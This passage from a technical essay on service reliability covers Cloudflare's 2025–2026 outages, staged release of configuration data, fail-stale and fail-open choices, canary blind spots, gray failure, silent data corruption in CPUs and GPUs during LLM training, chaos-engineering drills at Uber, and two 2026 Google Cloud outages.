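The engineers had staged the permission change, but each bad file it produced went to the whole network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose, because every five minutes the database could produce either a good file or a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, happened to fail too.

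Errors began at 11:28 UTC. By 13:37 engineers were confident that the file was the trigger, but they did not stop new files until 14:24. Most traffic recovered by 14:30, after they sent out an old file. If each server had kept its last good file and returned to it automatically, most of that delay would not have mattered.

The next outage came on 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished its repairs. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They gradually released a change that made servers inspect up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch, sent through the channel that reached every server within seconds.

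Engineers had used the switch before, but never on a rule that ran other rules. An older version of the traffic software skipped the rule, then failed when it tried to read the rule's missing results. Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The change that caused the outage was not urgent, since the testing tool had no effect on customers, yet it skipped the stages that the urgent protection had gone through.

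Cloudflare then made staged configuration its top priority, in a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". It concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

A task written for this programme caused the next failure. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for them. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked, which was risky, so engineers automated the work. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the new task queried for prefixes awaiting deletion but left that filter's value blank. The receiving program ignored the blank filter and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

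It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes in 50 minutes, or 22 a minute, before an engineer stopped it. At that rate it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. Customers could restore many prefixes themselves, but about 300 had also lost their settings. Cloudflare finished restoring those more than four hours after the deletions stopped. The company gives the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, although its timeline adds up to an hour less.

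Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) observes that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident. Cloudflare had planned to deploy staged snapshots of this data, but they were not yet in use. A repair programme therefore needs the same safeguards as any other work, even while those safeguards are incomplete. The manual process had dangers of its own, so the incident is not an argument for keeping it.

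### Cloudflare's claims and its later record

By May 2026, Cloudflare reported it had completed the work that would have avoided the November and December outages. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and rolls it back if they are bad. Cloudflare also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first. It says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly, but does not say how many exceptions, if any, remain.

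Later incidents were smaller. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) describes a hardware fault on 6 June that caused errors in Dallas for 20 minutes. It also reports that a fault in some security certificates broke connections to certain websites, and that the same kind of fault returned two days after Cloudflare had resolved it. This recurrence is more worrying than the hardware fault, which affected only Dallas. Pingoru's *Cloudflare incident* (2026) records a 59-minute problem on 12 June with the dashboard, where customers manage their settings. outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026) reports a similar problem in Europe on 20 November. Cloudflare continued to deliver stored pages during both dashboard problems.

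Another incident leaked customers' data. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that ran an AI model. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had set the model to accept 1,048,576 tokens (pieces of text), but the memory for processing them held only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch and assumed that SGLang would reject anything too long. Instead, between 27 August and 9 September, 155 responses to very long requests contained text from other customers' requests. As at CrowdStrike, two components had different limits, and engineers trusted one of them to catch the problem.

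None of these incidents stopped traffic across the whole network, which is consistent with Cloudflare's claims. But about six months without such an outage is weak evidence, because Prince wrote that before November 2025 the company had gone more than six years without one that stopped most of its core traffic. Counts of smaller incidents are also inconclusive. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* lists between 78 and 95 a month from April to August 2026, but it began tracking Cloudflare only in April, so it has no earlier figures for comparison.

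### Handling data as a release

The booking company's program should validate its list of blocked addresses as strictly as a file from outside the company, even though the company's own software produces the list. Before each release, software can check the list's size and format and compare it with the previous version. A rule that rejects any file more than 20% longer than the last would have stopped Cloudflare's duplicated rows well before they reached a limit. The company should then load the list into a real copy of the booking program and send it some test requests, because a separate validator may repeat the mistakes made in producing the file.

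Next, the company gives the list a version number and releases it in stages, as it would a program. The stages can be much shorter than those for code:

| Stage | Starts after | Requests using the new list |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 0 minutes | 1% |
| The rest of that cell | 1 minute | 10% |
| Two more cells | 2 minutes | 30% |
| All cells | 3 minutes | 100% |

Each list reaches every server before the next one is ready. If a list crashes the booking program and software withdraws it within a minute, about 6,000 requests fail, compared with 600,000 if every server had loaded it. One minute is too short to detect a small rise in errors, so only lists that closely resemble earlier ones should use this schedule. A list with a new column, or one that fails the length check for a legitimate reason, should follow the 30-hour schedule.

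Each server also keeps the last good version on its own disk. A version should count as good only after the server has run with it for some time, perhaps ten minutes, because CrowdStrike's faulty file had passed every check before it was loaded. If the booking program crashes soon after reading a new list, a small startup program can restore the old list before restarting the booking program, even without network access.

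### Failing open, closed or stale

When a server cannot use new data, it has three choices. It can fail stale, which means continuing with the last good data. It can fail open and let requests through without the check, or fail closed and refuse them. Cloudflare's rule is to fail stale where possible, and otherwise to choose between open and closed for each case. The booking company might decide as follows:

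| Data | First choice | If the old copy is missing or too old |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses | Stale, for up to a day | Open: some bots get in |
| Ticket prices | Stale, for up to an hour | Closed: stop selling the affected concerts |
| Staff permissions | Stale, for up to ten minutes | Closed: refuse access |
| Seats already sold | Closed | Closed: an old copy could sell a seat twice |

The time limits matter because old data can become dangerous. An employee who was dismissed this morning may still appear in yesterday's permissions.

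Failing open also takes more thought than avoiding a crash. In November, an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software kept running without usable bot data, but it gave every visitor a score of zero. It had in effect failed closed for websites that blocked suspected bots, because they then blocked real people. A better default would have been a score that let visitors in, or no score at all. Cloudflare's login product, by contrast, refused people it could not verify, which was inconvenient but kept strangers out of private applications.

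Failing open has another drawback for security checks, because an attacker who can break the check can get past it. A bank and a news site may reasonably choose differently, and Cloudflare has said that some of its services will probably let customers decide whether to fail open.

### Limiting the speed of deletions

Staging protects against bad deletions only if somebody notices them between stages, and a rollback does not restore the deleted data. After February's outage, Cloudflare planned to detect and automatically stop changes that happen too quickly or too broadly, much as AWS limited its server-removal tool after the S3 outage.

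Suppose the booking company has a task that deletes old customer accounts, normally about 20 an hour. The company could cap it at 40 an hour and require a person to approve anything beyond that. A task that mistakenly selected all 100,000 accounts would stop at 40. The task should also treat a blank filter as an error rather than a request to delete every account. It could also hide accounts for 30 days before erasing them, so that engineers can restore them by changing one setting. The cap would sometimes delay legitimate work, such as closing a business customer's 500 accounts, but that delay does little harm.

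### Urgent security fixes

Suppose attackers are using a flaw in the booking company's password-reset page to steal one account a minute, and engineers have a fix. They could send it to every server immediately, test it on one server for a minute first, or roll it out in four stages over half an hour (1% of traffic for 5 minutes, 10% for 10 minutes, 30% for 15 minutes, then 100%).

For comparison, assume that software detects and withdraws a bad fix within a minute if only some servers have it, but that repair takes 25 minutes if every server crashes, as in Cloudflare's December outage.

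| Route | Accounts stolen during the release | Requests that fail if the fix crashes servers at once | Requests that fail if it crashes them after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stages | 0 | 15 million | 15 million |
| One server for a minute, then all | 1 | 6,000 | 15 million |
| Four stages in 30 minutes | 24 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

People who favour a route without stages can argue that the 24 stolen accounts are a certain loss, whereas most fixes do not crash anything. If one fix in 100 did, attackers would steal about 2,400 accounts during staged rollouts for each 25-minute outage the four stages prevented, and many companies would rather have the outage. CrowdStrike argues that defenders must respond as quickly as attackers now move, and Prince says rapid updates to bot detection are critical because attackers keep changing their tactics. Stages can also block a repair by mistake,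 as they did at Flagsmith. When a company distributes a fix to customers' own machines, attackers who get an early copy may learn from it how to attack everyone still waiting.

One argument for keeping some stages is that engineers write urgent fixes in a hurry, which probably makes these fixes more likely than ordinary changes to be faulty. A fix that crashes the servers also protects nobody until it is repaired. Amazon shortens the waits for urgent changes instead of removing the stages, and Cloudflare rolled out its protection against the React flaw gradually even though attackers could already have been exploiting the flaw.

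The one-minute route has most of the advantages of both. It lets attackers steal about one account per fix and would catch an immediate crash like CrowdStrike's. It does not catch slower faults, so the half-hour route is better when nobody is exploiting the flaw yet. If attackers were stealing 100 accounts a minute, even a one-minute test would let them take 100 more, so the company could turn off the password-reset page while it tested the fix. This would stop the attackers, but customers would also be unable to reset their passwords in the meantime. As with any kill switch, engineers need to rehearse this beforehand.

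Engineers also use a fast route for changes that do not need it. CrowdStrike's file of 19 July was part of "regular operations" and gathered information about possible new attack techniques, so it could have waited a few hours. The booking company could choose the route by how urgent a change is, not by whether it is code or data. An engineer who wants the one-minute route would name the attack or outage that justifies it, and a second engineer would have to agree.

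When software runs on customers' machines, the customers bear the risks of both faulty updates and late ones, and may weigh them differently. A hospital might delay new detection data by several hours on its operating-theatre computers, while a bank under attack might want it within minutes. CrowdStrike's newer controls allow this choice. But if every customer waits for others to go first, nobody tests the update, so the supplier still needs a first group of its own.

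## Detecting failures that a canary misses

Engineers can detect a fault during a canary only if the fault affects the canary group before the bake time ends and changes something they measure. When a canary misses a fault, the countermeasure depends on which of these conditions was not met.

| Why the canary looks healthy | Example | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault needs an input that the canary never received | Google's policy with blank fields | Replayed, duplicated and artificial requests | Removing personal data and blocking real payments |
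| It affects few customers | A seat map that fails with one old screen reader | Canary customers chosen by type | Small groups test new features more often |
| It develops slowly | A program that gradually fills its memory | Longer bake times | Slower repairs |
| It appears only at full scale | The thread limit at Amazon Kinesis | Tests at full size | Extra servers |
| It leaves the measures unchanged | A wrong price on a page that loads normally | Client-side tests, checks of invariants, repeated computation | Extra computing, and deciding what counts as correct |

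An invariant is a statement that should always be true, for example that no seat has two owners.

### Rare inputs and small groups

If one request in 10 million is a refund for a cancelled festival, a canary with 1% of the booking company's traffic receives one about every 28 hours, which is longer than the first cell's bake time. The company can instead record an example of each unusual request and replay them against every new version. Replaying a thousand recorded requests at 100 a second takes ten seconds.

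Engineers can also send copies of live requests to a server that runs the new version and compare its replies with the ones customers received. The copies must not charge cards or reserve seats, so this method tests searches better than purchases. Copying 1% of searches adds about 1% to the database's search load. Engineers also have to filter out replies that differ for harmless reasons, such as a seat that sold between the two queries.

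Neither method supplies an input that nobody has sent before, such as the blank fields that crashed Google's Service Control. Programmers have to write or generate tests for such inputs.

Suppose a fault affects 20 of the company's 100,000 customers, all of whom use the same outdated screen reader. A random 1% canary has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including none of them. The canary would need about 14% of all customers to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20.

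A stratified canary includes some customers of every type. If the company distinguishes 50 types and turns on a new feature for two customers of each, 100 customers are enough to include two with the old screen reader. The company has to know in advance which differences matter and count errors separately for each type. Each of the 20 customers with the old screen reader also has a one in ten chance of testing any new feature, compared with one in 100 under random selection, so the company should at least rotate which of them it picks.

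### Cloudflare's resolver, January 2026

On 8 January 2026, some computers and phones that use Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, to look up network addresses could no longer find websites. In *What came first*, Cloudflare's own account, Neuteboom traces the fault to a change intended to save memory.

A DNS answer often contains an alias as well as an address. The name a user types may be an alias for a name at a hosting company, and the second name has the numeric address. When part of a stored answer had expired, the resolver fetched that part again and joined it to the rest. The new code joined them in a different order, so the alias sometimes came last.

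Most clients search the whole answer, so the order of the records doesn't affect them. But glibc, a library that many Linux programs use for DNS lookups, reads the records once from top to bottom. It skipped the address, which was listed under the hosting company's name, because it had not yet read the alias pointing to that name. It then read the alias and reached the end without finding an address. Three models of Cisco network switch restarted repeatedly when they received an answer in this order.

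| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | The change enters the test environment |
| 7 January 2026, 23:48 | The global release begins |
| 8 January, 17:40 | The release reaches 90% of servers |
| 8 January, 18:19 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 8 January, 18:27 | The rollback begins |
| 8 January, 19:55 | The rollback is complete |

The change spent four weeks in Cloudflare's test environment and then took about 18 hours to reach most servers. Neuteboom does not say which metrics engineers watched during that time, but a count of failed queries could easily have stayed normal, because the resolver sent an answer to every query.

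Cloudflare's original code put aliases first in its replies, but no test checked this because the DNS standard, written in 1987, is ambiguous about the order. Such a test would have taken almost no effort to write. Comparing the replies of the old and new versions would also have revealed the change, although engineers who thought the order didn't matter might have filtered it out.

Testing the new version with real client programs relies less on the engineers' judgement, because a program that uses glibc either finds the website or does not. The company then has to maintain a collection of old software and devices, and few people would think to include a network switch. Cloudflare has restored the old order, does not plan to change it again, and has proposed a clearer standard.

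### Slow faults and faults of scale

Extending the first cell's bake time from 24 hours to 48 would catch the memory fault that crashes the booking program after 40 hours, but would delay every ordinary release by a day.

Watching the trend in memory use is faster than waiting for a crash. If memory use climbs from 20% to 100% over 40 hours, it rises by two percentage points an hour, and the canary will differ clearly from its control within a few hours. The company could also send the canary twice its usual traffic. If each request leaks the same amount of memory, the canary would then crash after 20 hours.

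Waiting is a poor way to find faults that appear only after a particular event, such as the restart that exposed Datadog's faulty version of systemd. Engineers can trigger these events during the bake time by restarting components, renewing a certificate and switching to a backup database.

Other faults appear only when enough servers run the new version. Suppose the seat database in one cell can handle 1,200 queries a second and normally receives 500. A new version of the booking program makes three queries where the old one made one. With the new version on one of the cell's ten servers, the database receives 600 queries a second (450 + 150) and works normally. With the new version on all ten, it receives 1,500 and fails.

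Engineers can predict the query load of a full rollout by multiplying the canary's queries per request by the full traffic. This works when the load grows in proportion to the number of servers. At Kinesis, however, each server's thread count grew with the size of the whole group, and only a test at full size would have reliably shown which limit the group would reach first.

### Gray failure

A gray failure is a fault that users experience but the system's own health checks do not report. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud and defines them by comparing what the system's health monitor observes with what any program or person using the system observes.

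| | Users notice no problem | At least one user notices a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks pass | Healthy, or a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| Health checks fail | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, so recovery starts |

In one Azure case, a virtual machine (a rented server that shares a physical computer with others) lost most of its network traffic shortly after Azure moved it. Azure's management software monitored each virtual machine through heartbeats, regular messages that show it is running. A program on the same physical computer forwarded these heartbeats, so they never used the virtual machine's own external network connection. The software therefore classified the virtual machine as healthy, and nothing was repaired until a customer complained, although measurements inside the virtual machine had shown the drop in traffic almost at once.

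Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. In one Azure incident, a storage server was nearly full, but a bug hid this from the manager, which kept sending it data. The server repeatedly crashed, restarted and received more data until the manager removed it as beyond repair. That left less space on the other servers, which began to fail in the same way, and eventually much of the storage system went down.

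Extra equipment doesn't always help either. If a network has *n* central switches and a request needs replies from *m* servers, the chance that the request uses a particular switch is:

*1 − ((n − 1) / n)ᵐ*

If a request contacts 50 servers and each message crosses one of 16 switches at random, the request has a 96% chance of crossing any given switch at least once. One switch that silently drops some messages can therefore delay nearly every request, and adding switches adds more that could develop the fault. But when a switch stops completely, the network sends traffic around it.

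Huang and colleagues report that gray failure causes most cloud incidents, but they base this on experience at Azure and give no counts. There is more evidence that partial faults are common in hardware. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of equipment that kept working far below its normal speed, including processors that ran at half speed because they lacked power.

To detect gray failures, a company has to test its service as a customer would use it. The booking company could have programs in 20 cities buy a test ticket from each of its ten cells every minute. If each purchase takes ten requests, this adds about 33 requests a second, or 0.3% of normal traffic. Huang and colleagues warn that aggressive probing can further burden a struggling system, so the test programs should not retry. The programs also cover only the paths that someone thought to test.

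Real customers use more paths through the software than a canary does. The company's phone app could report when a page fails to load, although a phone with no connection can't send the report until it reconnects. Engineers can also track the number of visitors who complete a purchase, which falls if the "buy" button stops working, even if every page still loads.

Reports from many places also help locate the fault. At Azure, a virtual machine can crash because it cannot reach its disk over the network, and the computing, storage and networking teams have blamed one another for such crashes. Engineers resolved many cases by mapping the failures onto the network's layout and finding the equipment that the failures had in common. In Panorama, a system Huang has presented, any component can report problems it observes in others.

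### Processors that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no error. At Facebook, now Meta, a program that decompressed files needed to calculate each file's size. One core of one processor calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². The program treated the affected files as empty and never wrote them to the database. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the company's paper at length, says that the machine's logs were clean and that engineers had to reduce 430,000 lines of code to 60 to isolate the fault. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) reports that after engineers added those 60 lines to the company's regular tests, other machines failed too.

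A correct release can expose defects in processors. At Google, a harmless change to a shared library made servers use some rare instructions more often, and a data-analysis system began to give wrong answers. The errors all came from the same few machines, whose processors had manufacturing defects that affected those instructions. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few defective cores per several thousand machines, so a canary on one server would probably not include any of them.

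Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested more than one million processors in Alibaba's cloud over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 gave wrong results (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023). SIGARCH, a computer-architecture association, gives a rougher figure of about one in 1,000 for the large cloud companies, almost three times as high. Alibaba's rate varied from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 between processor designs, so the gap may come from differences in equipment.

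Alibaba caught 90% of its defective processors before putting them into service. Testing the rest of the fleet takes months, and some defects appear only at high temperatures or under heavy load. Wang and colleagues also found defects that the manufacturer's 633 tests did not detect.

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) describes two ways Meta tests its machines. Ripple runs tests alongside normal work, and Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, Ripple finds 70% of the corruption within 15 days. Finding the rest requires Fleetscanner, which tests each machine about every six months.

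### Corruption during AI training

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of GPUs (processors that perform many calculations at once) for months. The GPUs constantly exchange results, so one defective GPU can affect the whole model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a Meta report that silent corruption interrupted a training run on about 16,000 GPUs six times in 54 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions of a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of the total, to silent corruption and other numerical errors. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the failures that emerged at scale when Meta added GPUs from AMD.

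Faulty hardware can also corrupt a training job without interrupting it. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption, and trained identical models on them and on healthy machines. In the main training experiments, the loss, a measure of the model's error that engineers watch during training, stayed similar, but the models' internal values drifted apart. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the loss jumped on some of the faulty machines, and sometimes the corruption ruined the model.

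*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on AEGIS, a detector that ran for 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents on 13 defective GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused visible training failures. The 18 incidents amount to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers cannot rule out undetected incidents.

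AEGIS keeps its cost low by checking totals instead of repeating whole calculations. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which software combines two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, into a third, *C*. If **1** is a column of ones, a correct result satisfies:

*C***1** *= A(B***1***)*

The left side adds up each row of *C*, and the right side calculates the same totals without using *C*. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the multiplication takes about a billion steps and the check takes about three million, or 0.3% as many. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on healthy GPUs, so AEGIS recalculates suspicious results when a GPU is briefly idle. It also compares results that the training software already calculates twice to save memory. This comparison revealed 12 of the 18 incidents. When it checked only a sample of the totals, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

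Simpler alarms miss most corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in a GPU and found that only about 1% of corrupted results were infinite or not valid numbers, the values that training software commonly checks for. In the AEGIS study, the manufacturer's tests found two of eight defective machines. Those eight had already passed similar tests before they entered service, so they were harder for the tests to catch than a random sample of defective machines would be.

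A second ByteDance study suggests that GPUs also need testing throughout their lives. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs and found that 40% of the faults first appeared about a year after installation. Most failures in Alibaba's processors, by contrast, occurred before they entered service. Heavy use may wear out GPUs faster, but 23 GPUs is a small sample.

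Zheng and colleagues find defective GPUs by replaying the training step that went wrong, with the same data, on two groups of machines. Any difference between the groups' results indicates a fault, provided that healthy machines always produce identical results. Comparing results only where machines exchange data slowed the replay by 4.3%, while checking every operation made it take almost eight times as long. ByteDance therefore uses the faster comparison to find the suspect group and resume training, then examines that group in detail.

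Other methods are meant to limit the damage while training continues. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) repeat the latest training step when its result looks harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) recalculate only the most vulnerable parts of the computation, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Both groups tested small models, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so their overheads may not apply to the largest runs.

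### Checking what the software promises

Software bugs can silently violate a program's guarantees, just as faulty hardware can. AEGIS detected one such case, in which the training software read invalid data and wrote outside its assigned memory. The bug that leaked text between Cloudflare's AI customers in 2026 also produced replies that could pass for normal ones.

Checking invariants can detect these violations without anyone knowing the cause. The booking company promises to sell each seat once. Two sales of the same seat could come from a bug in the booking program, a mistake while moving a city between cells, or one of the defects Google found, in which a core broke the locks that should let only one program change a record at a time. A single query for seats with two owners would find the duplicate sale in all three cases. The company could run it every few minutes on a copy of the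 database, to avoid slowing sales, and compare its tickets with the payment company's records every night. Customers may already hold the duplicate tickets by the time a check finds them.

Some promises need a specially designed test. To check that customers never receive one another's data, the company could give a test customer a unique name and search the replies sent to other customers for it. Other promises, such as keeping search results relevant or an AI model's answers from becoming worse, are hard to state precisely enough for software to check.

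Repeating a calculation requires no invariant, but repeating every calculation would double the company's computing. At Alibaba's overall rate, the chance that at least one of the booking company's 100 servers has a defective processor is about 3.5%, assuming one processor each. If its cloud provider tests processors as thoroughly as Alibaba does before putting them into service, the chance falls to about 0.35%, not counting defects that the tests miss. The company can reasonably limit the repetition to calculations where a mistake is expensive, such as the total it charges to a card. If those use 1% of its computing, repeating them adds 1% to the total.

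The second calculation should run on a different server. Google found a core that encrypted data wrongly but decrypted its own output correctly. A check on the same core would have passed, but decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. The company still needs its nightly comparison with the payment records, because a bug in the pricing code would give the same wrong total on both servers.

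## Judging whether the safeguards work and what they cost

Bulkheads, circuit breakers and spare zones do little during normal operation, so engineers test whether they work by making parts of the system fail at a time they choose. It is much harder to tell whether the safeguards reduce outages, and by enough to justify their cost.

### Making things fail on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure, such as a slow reply or a dead server. Netflix pioneered the practice, which many engineers now call chaos engineering, with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's own servers. According to *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of research and industry writing, engineers first record the system's normal behaviour and predict how it will respond to a fault. They then inject the fault and compare the result with normal behaviour. Software stops the experiment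 if performance falls below a set limit.

The booking company could run four kinds of test:

| Test | What engineers do | What it can reveal | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Delay the recommendation program's replies to two seconds in one cell | A missing timeout or bulkhead | Several dependencies slowing down together |
| Zone removal | Move traffic out of one zone in steps, during a busy hour | Programs that still call that zone, or too little spare capacity | A zone that dies suddenly, halfway through a sale |
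| Rollback | Restore the previous version in one healthy cell | Data that the old version cannot read | A rollback while the deployment tools are down |
| Recovery | Build a cell from backups with nothing else running | Circular dependencies and unusable backups | Thousands of servers restarting at once |

Testing the loss of a zone at night shows almost nothing about capacity. With a tenth of the usual traffic, losing one zone raises the load on each of the two remaining zones from about 330 requests a second to 500, but in a busy hour each would have to handle 5,000. Companies also tend to neglect the recovery test, as AWS did with S3 before 2017. Google recommends testing whether programs can start from cold, which they rarely have to do in normal operation.

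Engineers disagree about where to run such tests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), another review, finds that some writers prefer isolated environments because an experiment can harm customers. Others think the method's real benefit comes from testing in production, since test systems behave differently. The review favors production, as long as engineers can control the fault.

Duration matters as well. A ten-minute drill might well have missed the slowly growing backlog of expired leases that overloaded EC2 in October 2025.

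### Uber's drills

*Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a testing programme at the ride-hailing company. Uber ran in two regions, each large enough to carry all of its traffic, but needed that full reserve for fewer than 20 hours a year. It therefore decided to run less important programs on the spare capacity and shut them down if a region failed at a busy time.

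This is safe only if the critical programs can manage without the others, and many could not. Uber examined live requests and source code and found 4,155 unsafe dependencies, in which a more important program would fail without a less important one. After teams fixed these, engineers gradually blocked requests to the less important programs until all were blocked. They also rehearsed full failovers about 43 times in production and more than 70 times in a test environment. The production drills revealed local problems that earlier tests had missed, such as slower responses from drivers at certain airports.

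New versions of critical programs must now run for five minutes without the less important ones before they leave the canary zone. Over 45 days, this check covered about 8,000 deployments a week and caught three new unsafe dependencies. Bansal and colleagues credit their source-code analysis with catching most unsafe dependencies earlier. The check may also have missed some, because five minutes could be too short to exercise all the code.

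A real failover on 26 January 2026 lasted about 17 hours. The replacement capacity was ready in about eight minutes, and core trips in Uber's top 100 cities stayed 99.97% available. This is good evidence that the design can work, but the availability figure covers only the trips Uber had set out to protect and excludes the programs it had shut down. The 43 drills also can't rule out occasional failure. Even if every drill had gone perfectly, a method that fails in one failover out of 15 would have about a 5% chance of passing all 43.

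Another Uber team tests what customers see. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model operates Uber's apps as a customer would while a second tool makes programs in the data centre fail. Each test has a matching run without these faults, so engineers can discard failures that have other causes. Since early 2024 the system has run more than 180,000 tests of 47 tasks, such as requesting a trip.

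It found 23 weaknesses. Twelve could stop customers from getting trips or meals, or drivers from completing trips. Two crashed the app, which tests of the data-centre programs could not have shown. The median repair took 64 days because no customer was suffering yet and teams had other commitments. A company that counts the weaknesses it finds should therefore also count those still open.

Uber injects these faults only into requests from test accounts, since an experiment on real requests could leave a rider stranded. Engineers learn little about overload from these tests, because retries from a few hundred test accounts will not start a retry storm.

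### What studies of outages can establish

Drills show whether one company's safeguards respond to chosen failures. To learn how services fail in general, researchers collect reports of outages. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) gathered 1,247 news stories and company reports on 597 unplanned outages at 32 services between 2009 and 2015. On average, 25 of the services were down for more than 0.1% of the year, and actual downtime may have been higher because many outages go unreported.

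Nearly all of these services had backups. Gunawi and colleagues found that a backup helps only if software detects the failure, the failover code runs correctly, and the backup itself works. They found outages caused by a fault at each of these steps, including generators that never started and certificates whose expiry nobody was monitoring.

In *Evolve or Die*, Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016) used internal records to analyse more than 100 serious failures in Google's networks. The failures were spread evenly across the types of network, and across the data plane, the control plane and the management plane, which consists of the tools and procedures that staff use to maintain the network. A company that protects only the path of users' requests would therefore leave much of the risk unaddressed. Management work has caused at least 58% of Google's data-centre network outages since 2018.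 Bansal and colleagues also cite research that identified faulty interactions between systems as a leading cause of incidents at Google, Azure and AWS.

These studies help identify where problems occur, but none of them isolates the effect of decoupling. One reason is that successful containment leaves little evidence. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* draws on seven years of Facebook's records and notes that spare hardware and alternative routes can hide device failures from users. AWS promises a public report only when a failure affects a significant share of a service or its control plane, or cuts off power or the network. It lists 18 such reports since 2011. A fault that stayed inside one small cell would probably not qualify. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas public bodies evaluate the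 reliability of cars.

Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret, because those that build cells and automated canaries usually have more engineers, more traffic and more complicated software, and each of these affects the number of outages. Comparing one company before and after it adds the safeguards is not much better. Uber's regional failovers fell from 25 in 2020 to 13 in 2023, before it introduced its new design. If the project had started in 2021, people might have credited it with the decline.

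A company could in principle run a controlled experiment. Suppose each of the booking company's ten cells has one serious failure a year, and engineers give a new safeguard to five cells chosen at random. If it halves the failures, the years of operation needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this are about:

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 47*

With five cells in each group, the experiment would take more than nine years, and the company would rewrite much of its software in that time. Counting frequent small failures, such as brief slowdowns, would shorten the experiment, but a safeguard that prevents small failures may not prevent large ones.

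### Two Google Cloud outages in 2026

Individual outages at least show which boundaries held. On 20 August 2026, an outage in Google's Oregon region left other regions unaffected. Planned work on fibre-optic cables had unexpectedly reduced capacity between the region's data centres, and the network became congested when software failed to reroute the traffic. According to Google Cloud (2026), this slowed Spanner, a database whose copies must agree on each change, and then the storage, login and server-rental services that depended on such systems. Retries increased the load further. Engineers moved traffic away from the damaged network, and the main disruption ended after 2 hours and 22 minutes, once they had restored the cables.

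Two months later, one of the three zones in Google's London region lost power. Google Cloud (2026) traces this to a sequence that began with a safety test:

1. A generator test on 14 October revealed faults, and staff disconnected one of the two main power feeds for repairs.
2. On 20 October, an underground cable failed outside the site and cut off the other feed.
3. The controller that should have started the generators detected voltage on the far side of the disconnected feed and concluded that the site still had power.
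4. A standby controller had the same logic and used the same sensors, so it made the same mistake.
5. Staff tried to switch the supply remotely, but the control system blocked them because of the false reading. The batteries ran out within minutes.

Staff connected another supply less than an hour after the servers lost power. Checking the storage systems took much longer, and the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card for several hours, and that the outage affected video links for court hearings in England and Wales.

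Failover had mixed results. Bigtable, a database, switched to copies in other zones as designed for customers who had set this up. But the redirected work overloaded the two surviving zones, and some customers could not move their servers there because no capacity was left. Apigee X, which manages traffic between programs, kept three copies of its data and could survive the loss of one, but a scheduling error had put two of them in the failed zone. BigQuery, a data-analysis service, limited requests too broadly, so about 1% of some types of request failed even for certain customers outside that zone.

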